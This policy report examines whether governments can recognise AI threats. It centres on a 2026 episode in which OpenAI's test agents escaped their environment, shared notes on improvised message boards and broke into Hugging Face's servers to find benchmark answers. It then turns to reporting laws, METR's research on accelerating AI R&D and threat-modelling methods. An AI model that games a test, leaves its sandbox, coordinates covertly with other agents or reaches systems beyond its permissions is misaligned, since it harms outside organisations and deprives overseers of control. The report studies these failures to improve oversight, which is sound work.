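# Government awareness of AI threats: why threat modelling, forecasting and emergency planning matter alongside technical expertise

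## Who in government must recognise an AI threat

Government awareness of AI threats is the ability of public officials to notice when something in artificial intelligence has become dangerous and to respond in time to help. Governments have prepared for advanced AI mainly by hiring people who understand machine learning, or training software on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. The systems these people study increasingly work as agents, which carry out long sequences of actions on a computer to reach a goal, with little supervision. In 2026 three American companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. No US federal law required the companies to tell the government.

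An official has threat awareness if they can recognise when information about AI signals danger and know what to do with it. For example, a committee aide with threat awareness who reads that a model reached the internet during a supposedly offline test sees why that matters outside the company and knows whom to call that afternoon. Technical talent means people trained to build, test or analyse machine-learning systems, such as the engineer who designed the offline test. Some of them also have threat awareness, but a government can't assume it has gained that by hiring them.

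Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, for example when a gang sends an agent into a hospital's records and then demands a ransom. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, as when a model keeps running on outside servers after its developer has ordered a shutdown. Victims, banks and police all come across misuse, but the early evidence of a loss of control is mostly in the developer's own logs, so the developer is likely to find out first.

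A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2026. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do now. One example is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

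### What each group can do, and where it gets its information

Legislators can pass statutes, fund agencies, call witnesses and write to companies. Their staff do much of the reading, and a good deal of what they read or hear comes from the developers. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave staff of a House committee separate classified briefings on their newest models and what those models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Members can also consult people outside the companies. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes a session planned for 16 September with three speakers who study or warn about AI risks, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An individual member can write to a company to request records but cannot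 easily make it hand them over.

Intelligence and defence officials watch hostile states and criminal groups, and protect government networks. They and the White House offices that advise the president on technology and cybersecurity can act faster than a legislature. In June 2026, two of those White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A month earlier, officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the AI that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

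By August the White House had settled on a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government early access to models with advanced cybersecurity skills. Agencies would then test the models in what Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a classified benchmarking process. Semafor reported that access would begin 30 days before release.

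These officials, too, learn a great deal from the companies they watch. In April, OpenAI demonstrated a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) noted that government applicants for access went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

Emergency managers plan for disasters and coordinate the response, whatever the cause. Most have no particular reason to follow AI. California is an exception, because a 2025 state law known as SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. Developers must also send periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally, according to the Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration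 Center*. A California Assembly analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. The reports go to the legislature and the governor, and CalMatters (2025) reported that those copies may also be redacted.

Governments have put much of their technical talent into specialist testing bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and publishes some of its results. Both can tell a minister or a committee what a model can do, if the company gives them access to it.

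That proviso applies almost everywhere. Developers choose which internal tests to run, keep the logs, and know about models that outsiders have not heard of. California's rule on internal use is one of the few that apply before a model is released, and it is hard to say how well it works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

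### The breach of Hugging Face

She said so at a hearing about OpenAI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack.

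By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw early signs of this in late May, when it observed an agent using a message board and found instances of internet access that the test rules did not allow. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board and did not understand what communication between the agents meant. They had the damaged system repaired, and the tests continued.

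The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, KQED reported, and told the public on 16 July. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI yet knew whose agents they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the hack had affected its data, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a different account from Reuters' sources, who said the two companies first communicated on 20 July. An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July led its security team to investigate, and on 20 July the team connected that activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, roughly eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs.

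The first public sign that the US government knew came two days later, on 23 July. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they hoped to work with industry to understand how companies could better secure the places where they develop and test models.

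California had a law written for AI incidents, but it did not help the state's emergency managers. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A legal commentary by LawAI found that three of the statute's four categories of incident plainly did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. LawAI thought the breach might meet some of these conditions, but found it far from clear that it met them all. On the state's reading, OpenAI therefore did not have to report the breach to the emergency office, even though it was about as close to an early sign of loss of control as anyone had seen outside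 a laboratory.

Federal testing would not necessarily have caught it either. The model that drove most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review that begins 30 days before release would not cover it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House framework also had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

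### The disclosures that followed

Other companies then reviewed their own records. Anthropic checked more than 141,000, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Within about a week, Meta had disclosed a similar case. An outside testing firm had misconfigured the evaluation and accidentally given the model internet access, according to a report summarised by Fortune (2026).

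These disclosures were voluntary, and they came quickly after OpenAI made the first. The next disclosure came from two Reuters reporters, Seetharaman and Satter. Their 4 September article, *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, described how agents had taken over a little-used German wiki for programmers. From May onwards the agents used it as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Two outside researchers had found the wiki in late August by searching the web for traces of such behaviour. According to the reporters' sources, OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the episode did not belong in its report on the Hugging Face breach because it was unrelated, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation.

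European regulators were better placed than American ones, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay, and OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. The European Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came early enough to serve as a warning. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing this kind of behaviour, according to PYMNTS, which cited Reuters. Later in September the company published six more reports of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

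Outsiders could study the July breach only on OpenAI's terms. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, received access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded late May, when OpenAI staff first noticed something. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the incident. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

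Political attention was slow to arrive, then grew quickly. In early September, Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) found no committee preparing a hearing, although 20 representatives had asked for one. On 10 September, Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) reported that a group of House members launched an AI safety caucus the same week, citing the breach.

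Better-informed officials would not necessarily have prevented any of this, because in June the signs were visible only inside OpenAI. Without access to the logs, even an official with perfect judgement would have been as surprised as everyone else on 21 July. Part of the remedy is therefore a duty to report, worded to cover the kinds of incident that actually happen.

But OpenAI had the logs, and it employs some of the most accomplished machine-learning researchers in the world. One of its teams saw the behaviour in May, yet the people in charge of the response in July still did not understand what they were dealing with. This was partly a failure of escalation, which means passing a warning from the person who receives it to someone with the authority to act. It also seems to have been partly a failure to see that an odd technical event was dangerous. The models' abilities had been measured.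 When OpenAI (2026) announced the breach, it cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute which showed that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyber operations. But someone still had to work out beforehand what such a model might do inside a company's network with its usual safeguards off, and who should be told if it did.

Government agencies that hire from the same pool of researchers could repeat the mistake. A 2024 paper had already argued that machine-learning expertise would not be enough. What must legislators, security officials, emergency managers and government testers know that a machine-learning expert would not necessarily be able to tell them?

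## The argument that machine-learning expertise is not enough

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US federal government would cope with a sudden national security threat from AI. It divides the work into three stages. In the detection stage, officials receive information about the threat. In the escalation stage, they recognise that the information indicates a threat and pass it to senior officials. In the response stage, the government intervenes effectively and in time.

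Wasil and colleagues wrote scenarios to find the weak points. In one, a company hands most of its AI research over to its own AI system and loses control of it. In another, a foreign state steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with enough computers can use to run a copy. In a third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, and someone then finds a cheap way around the safeguards. For each scenario, they asked what the government would find out, who would hear about it and what those people could do. They did not interview or test any officials, and they call the scenarios "merely illustrative". The scenarios can show where a warning might get lost, but not how often real officials would lose it.

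They found a gap at every stage. Detection depended heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to send the government the results of their safety tests. But if engineers noticed a worrying ability halfway through development, outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone. The signs at OpenAI in May 2026 were of this kind, because staff noticed odd behaviour that the test was not designed to measure. President Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025.

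The escalation gap can begin with a staffer who hears that a new model has a dangerous ability but does not know whom to tell. If the staffer reaches a senior official, that official may lack the background to see why the news matters and may dismiss it. Even an official who takes it seriously may not know whom to call.

National security officials had only recently begun to think about many of these scenarios, and experts disagreed about what a good response would look like. Some options are also available only for a limited time. For example, nobody can take back a model's weights once someone has stolen or published them.

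Most of the paper's recommendations address one or two of these stages. Regular interviews with company employees, for example, help only with detection. Only two recommendations address all three stages: a dedicated emergency preparedness office, and more "expertise and threat awareness", built through briefings, hearings, training and discussion within government. Wasil and colleagues call machine-learning talent essential, but they also name three skills that "do not fully overlap with technical AI expertise". Threat modelling means identifying who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and how likely and severe each outcome is. Capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by a given date and stating how uncertain the estimate is. Preparedness planning means deciding before an emergency who will act, on what signal, and with what powers and resources.

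### The argument in four premises

Wasil and colleagues make this case in a single paragraph. Spelled out, it depends on four claims:

1. A warning helps only if the person who receives it can see that it is one.
2. Some dangerous capabilities do not look dangerous.
3. The skills that reveal the danger overlap only partly with skill in machine learning.
4. Briefings and training can supply those skills.

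A warning is useless to someone who can't recognise it, and recognising a danger has to mean more than having heard of it. In the loss-of-control scenario, some national security officials know about the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI systems at an increasing pace. They don't dismiss the idea, but they give it little attention because they think China and AI-enabled weapons matter more.

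To rank threats like this, officials need forecasters to estimate how likely each one is and how soon it could arrive. Wasil and colleagues are right that emergency preparedness does not require precise likelihoods, but officials with many threats to consider and few staff still need rough ones.

### When AI research speeds itself up

AI that accelerates AI research is also the paper's main example of a capability that a senior official might not find threatening. The example was hypothetical in 2024, but in November 2026 METR published evidence that something like it was happening at Anthropic.

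*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by a small METR team. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

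These figures are uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't properly check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

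An official who had never thought about the subject might see no danger in this finding, because there is no visible harm and a company's products are improving faster, which its investors want and a minister for industry would welcome. To see the danger, the official has to know that better AI can do more of the research that leads to still better AI, and notice that the government's own preparations are running on the old timetable. If an agency has allowed two years to prepare for a new ability and the pace of progress doubles, it has only one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, warned that automating AI research might compress many years of progress into months, with potentially enormous implications for national security.

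In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves for overall progress to double, and the result is larger than the headline figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Cotra notes that AI improves through both more computing power for training and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. She allows for other assumptions and uses a range of two to three times.

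Better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour. Her final figure is perhaps ten, though she stresses how uncertain it is. Anthropic staff, asked informally, put it at about 12.

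So an official who takes "twice as fast" to mean that each researcher gets twice as much done could be wrong by a factor of five. This arithmetic requires no training in machine learning, but it does require the habit of asking what a growth rate implies, which many good engineers have never needed.

A company's wording can also make a warning sound like reassurance. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its own development, and AI plausibly explains the difference. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version of the report, as Brinsa reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate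 there was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. An official who read only the public version in August would have had little reason to follow up.

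Even specialists were surprised by how much AI research accelerated. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) They were surprised partly because they lacked access to data that include unreleased models, which show the acceleration much more clearly. METR already understood why acceleration would matter. It had criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May for missing the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it (METR, 2026).

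Some politicians did react quickly. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report about three weeks after METR published. In a follow-up letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) wrote that his committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country. However, he was responding to a warning that METR had already interpreted for him rather than to raw benchmark scores. His case suggests that legislators can see this danger once someone explains it, so the premise holds best for raw evidence that no one has yet explained.

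### Three people read the same test result

It is harder to settle whether the explanation has to come from someone other than a machine-learning expert. Suppose a government tester sends an engineer, an intelligence analyst and an emergency manager the following invented result. With its usual safeguards off, a new model took over the administrator's account on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, at a median cost of $200. In two attempts it also left notes in a shared folder, which it read in later attempts.

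The engineer asks whether ten attempts are enough, how closely the network resembled a real one, and whether anyone was defending it. These are good questions that the other two might not think to ask. But the engineer sees the shared folder as a fault in the test, because each attempt should start fresh, and so locks the folder and runs the test again. OpenAI's staff did something similar in July 2026, when they repaired a damaged system and let the tests continue.

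The analyst notices the $200 because a criminal gang that could never recruit a skilled hacker can afford it. The analyst may be able to name a few such gangs and the hospitals they have tried to rob, but may also mistake seven out of ten for the odds against a real company with a security team. The notes are puzzling to an analyst, who looks for an adversary, because no person told the model to leave them.

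The emergency manager thinks about what would happen if forty hospitals lost their records on the same morning, including which of them keep paper backups, who could declare an emergency and who would have to phone whom. But the manager probably classifies this scenario as a cyberattack. The state already has a plan for cyberattacks, which begins when something stops working, so notes in a test folder wouldn't trigger it.

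The engineer, the analyst and the manager would do better to read the page together than separately. All three have a reason to pass over the notes, which could be the most important thing on the page because they show that separate runs of a model have found a way to share information that nobody intended. Someone needs to ask what models that do this could manage outside the test, and at what point the government would want to hear about it. Each of the three contributes something the others lack. The engineer can explain how the notes got there, the analyst is used to tracing an attack step by step, and the manager knows how to set a trigger, which is a condition that officials agree in advance will start an emergency plan.

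This thought experiment is unfair to some engineers, since many people who test AI models for a living also think hard about how those models could do harm. It would be just as easy to invent an engineer who spotted the notes at once. The limited real evidence comes from cases like OpenAI's, which make it plausible that people can have technical skill without threat awareness. A government can't learn from such cases how often this happens, or how many forecasters to hire for every ten engineers.

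The claim that briefings and training can supply the missing skills has the least support. Wasil and colleagues point to hearings, Senate forums and a House task force as examples of the right sort of effort, but offer no evidence that these made anyone better at spotting a threat. The claim also fails to separate recognising a warning sign from modelling and forecasting threats. An hour's briefing might teach a committee aide that self-accelerating research is a warning sign, and whom to call about it, but it would not make the aide a forecaster. Briefings might spread basic recognition widely and cheaply, but a government will have to hire people, or train them for much longer, to do the modelling and forecasting.

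### The case for hiring technical staff first

In 2025 LawAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a report on how the US government could bring in outside experts during an AI crisis. It is also a strong case for putting technical staff first. The government has some AI specialists, including at CAISI and the National Laboratories, but the teams are generally small and overstretched. Most of the relevant experts work elsewhere, and the leading AI companies alone employ hundreds of them. In a crisis the government might have only days to respond, but even the faster federal hiring routes usually take three to six months. The highest security clearances can take more than a year, and people who are not US citizens usually can't get one at all.

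On this view, being aware of a threat is easier than responding to it. An official who understands that a model is copying itself from one network to another still has to find somebody who can work out how to stop it, and nobody learns to do that from a briefing. Permanently employing hundreds of specialists at salaries that compete with the private sector would be too expensive, and federal pay ceilings would probably make it impossible.

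The report's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together and can start work at short notice. The reservists stay at their ordinary jobs until an official decides that a crisis has begun, and the official may have to decide on evidence as ambiguous as a few notes in a folder. LawAI and the institute deliberately limited their report to incidents already under way, so it does not cover who would notice one. They also found that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess candidates quickly, so even recruiting engineers depends on what non-engineers know about AI.

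The two positions are closer than they look. The surge-capacity report cites Wasil and colleagues on the likelihood of a crisis, and one of its eight categories of AI security talent is "systems safety and risk governance", which must include some threat modelling. If CAISI could afford only one more hire, an engineer might well be the right choice. But briefing a few dozen congressional aides would cost far less than that engineer's salary, so a government could usually do both.

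### The planners who are already there

Agencies have employed threat analysts and emergency planners since long before AI became a concern. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists 32 core capabilities that the country needs in a disaster. It also carries out a national risk assessment to identify which realistic threats would be hardest to manage, what their effects would be and what the country would need to cope. Intelligence agencies have spent decades working out what terrorists and hostile states might do next. If the government already employs all these people, perhaps it lacks knowledge of AI instead, and machine-learning experts are the obvious people to provide it. In that case, the argument would support the same policy it was meant to criticise.

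FEMA's method suggests why having planners is not enough. Planners begin by choosing realistic threats, and if nobody lists AI, they never assess its effects or the resources they would need. Wasil and colleagues found no AI-related risk in FEMA's National Preparedness Report, and recommended adding AI to the catastrophic risks that the preparedness system covers. In the 2023 edition of that report, FEMA also identified significant gaps in planning, training and exercises for emergencies in general. Planners who lack training for familiar emergencies are unlikely to look for new hazards from AI.

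But the objection does change the remedy. Teaching an experienced threat analyst about AI may be quicker than teaching an engineer threat analysis, and it would work well for misuse, because misuse has a culprit whose motives and methods the analyst can study. It would work less well for loss of control, because an analyst who has spent twenty years asking who is behind an attack would need to learn to take seriously an incident with nobody behind it. In the paper's scenario, the officials who worry about AI mostly worry about misuse and competition with China, perhaps because those resemble the work they already do.

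### Awareness without authority

Officials who see the danger and have the right experts on call may still lack the power to act. In their scenario, Wasil and colleagues write that the government should halt further development of the system and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting runaway AI research. That would require legal powers over a private company, and they acknowledge that the government may need to have those powers before the emergency begins.

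British politicians ran into a milder version of the same problem in 2026. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face breach (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. On 30 November another MP, David Reed, asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his US counterparts about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. The minister Chris Elmore replied that the government was "closely monitoring developments" and talked regularly with the United States, but he did not say whether the proposals had come up (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

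Byrne got a clearer answer on 4 December, when Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White, declined to give his committee the redacted evidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with them, but said the evidence could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His committee needed the evidence rather than another briefing on why the acceleration mattered.

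Training officials would not give a government new powers, and without those, greater awareness would mostly lead to better-informed letters. But legislators have to vote for new powers, and they are unlikely to do so for a danger they don't recognise. Officials also may not think to use the tools they already have. In June 2026 the White House simply asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Congress can subpoena company documents, and Mowshowitz urged it to do so to get METR's full findings. Someone on a committee would first have to understand why a partly redacted report about the pace of one company's research justified a subpoena.

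## Threat modelling: tracing how an AI system could lead to harm

A committee that obtained METR's unredacted findings would still have to work out whom faster AI research could hurt, how, and how badly. Threat modelling is a method for doing this. A threat model is often a diagram of the steps that lead to harm, with an estimate for each step, and it may end in a single figure for the harm expected in a year.

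Officials also receive capability evaluations, scenarios and risk registers, which look like threat models but contain only part of one. A capability evaluation records what a model did in a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats the abilities that such tests measure as sources of risk rather than risks, because harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they target and how well the target defends itself. A scenario, like those of Wasil and colleagues, describes one possible course of events without estimating how likely it is. A risk register lists hazards, perhaps with a score and the name of a responsible official beside each, but does not explain how any of them would come about. A threat modeller might pick a hazard from the register, write a few scenarios to find the steps that could lead to it, and then use evaluations to estimate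 how likely some of those steps are.

### From an attacker to an estimate

The modeller begins by naming the actor or the failure. For misuse, this means choosing a type of attacker, a target and a method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nine combinations, ranging from amateurs sending deceptive emails to states stealing secrets. It excludes combinations that made little sense, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

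Next come the steps that the attacker must complete, and the chance of completing each one if the earlier steps have worked. The modeller also estimates how many attempts to expect and how much damage a success would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the result as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

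Suppose a government wants to know how often criminal or political groups might interrupt the supply from a water or power utility. Every figure in this table is invented.

| Input | Invented figure | Who could best estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that might attack a utility | 1,000 | Intelligence analysts, police |
| Share that try in a given year | 5% | Intelligence analysts, police |
| Chance of getting into the office network | 0.2 | The utility's security staff |
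| Chance of crossing into the network that controls the equipment | 0.1, or 0.3 with AI | Control engineers, with machine-learning testers for the effect of AI |
| Chance of then interrupting the supply | 0.3 | Plant operators |
| Damage from each success | $200 million | Emergency managers, economists |

Without AI, 5% of 1,000 groups each make one attempt a year, for a total of 50 attempts. Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 chance of success, so the government should expect 50 × 0.006 = 0.3 successes a year, or about one every three years. The expected damage is $60 million a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 26%.

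If an AI system raises the chance of crossing into the control network from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected number of successes rises to 50 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 a year. Expected damage triples to $180 million, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%.

The change from 0.1 to 0.3 is an example of uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. People report uplift both as a difference (here 20 percentage points) and as a ratio (here threefold), and the two can give very different impressions. An increase from 1% to 3% is also threefold, but the difference is only 2 percentage points.

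Because the chances multiply, tripling any one of them would triple the total, but some are already too high to triple. An AI system that got every attacker into the office network would raise the total fivefold, while one that got every attacker from there into the control network would raise it tenfold. AI can therefore make the most difference at the step where attackers now fail most often. For much the same reason, Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

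AI may change the other inputs too. If easier attacks led 10% of the groups to try instead of 5%, the 0.9 would become 1.8. Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effect on the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, and found that no single factor consistently accounted for most of the increase.

The last task is to find where a safeguard would cut the chain. If training the utility's staff to run the plant by hand reduced the chance of interrupting the supply from 0.3 to 0.1, expected successes would fall from 0.9 back to 0.3. This would cancel the whole effect of AI without any change to the AI system. A government that looked only at the model might never consider this option.

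Developers can also break the chain at another point by limiting who can use a model. For a model able to carry out a full attack on a simulated company network, Anterola and colleagues calculated that keeping the additional harm below $1 billion a year would require reducing attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if anyone could use the model. They call the figure illustrative because it depends on values they chose, but an auditor can check it.

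### Trees, and where the numbers come from

Attackers usually have more than one way in. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. If the attacker needs every item on a branch, the modeller multiplies their chances of success. If any one item is enough, the modeller works out the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from one. Suppose deceptive emails have a 0.1 chance of getting attackers into the utility's office network and an unrepaired software flaw has a 0.11 chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.89), or about 0.2, the figure in the table. Blocking every deceptive email would lower it only to 0.11.

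An event tree starts from something that has already gone wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Suppose the attackers have reached the control network. An alarm sounds 80% of the time, and operators then isolate the equipment quickly enough in seven cases out of eight. The supply fails in the 20% of cases with no alarm and in another 10% where the operators are too slow, which gives the table's 0.3. A perfect alarm would cut this to about 0.13, while perfect operators would cut it only to 0.2, so the utility should look at the alarm first. Engineers also use fault trees, which start from a failure and work back to its possible causes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe was a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

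Past attacks provide a few of the numbers a risk model needs, but victims conceal many attacks and attackers rarely publicise their failures. No formula converts an AI model's test score into a chance of success against a real target. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the study by Murray and colleagues, therefore recommends collecting experts' judgements through a structured process called expert elicitation, which the nuclear industry also uses.

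Murray and colleagues tried this on one of their nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew values from the ranges and calculated the total each time, producing a spread of possible totals instead of a single one.

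The process takes weeks or months for each scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

### What a machine-learning expert can supply

In the utility example, machine-learning skill is essential for only one number, the rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and that number is hard to get right. Anterola and colleagues discuss a test in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. A good tester would point out two problems with entering 0.2 in the threat model. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The model also began each attempt with a fixed way into the network, so the test did not measure how often it could get in.

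But the tester has no special knowledge of how many groups want to attack a utility or whether its operators can run the pumps by hand. Estimating damage also takes its own expertise. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime reported to it in 2024. Anterola and colleagues instead start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate includes unreported losses and spending on defence. An analyst who took the FBI's figure as the worldwide total would start about thirty times too low, and testing AI models would not reveal the mistake.

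Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that useful estimates require both deep knowledge of the field under threat and an understanding of AI. They said few people have both.

### A model of one kind of bioterrorism

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model simple enough for a legislator to follow. It covers only attacks in which one person or a very small group makes a virus that causes an epidemic. It leaves out state weapons programmes, and also anthrax and other agents that would need a separate analysis.

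The model has six inputs. The first four are the number of people of a given type, the share who could make such a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would still catch or stop, and the share who would try in a given year. Righetti estimated these separately for three groups, made up of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. The last two inputs, also Righetti's estimates, are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths if it does (2.5 million). The evidence came from past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

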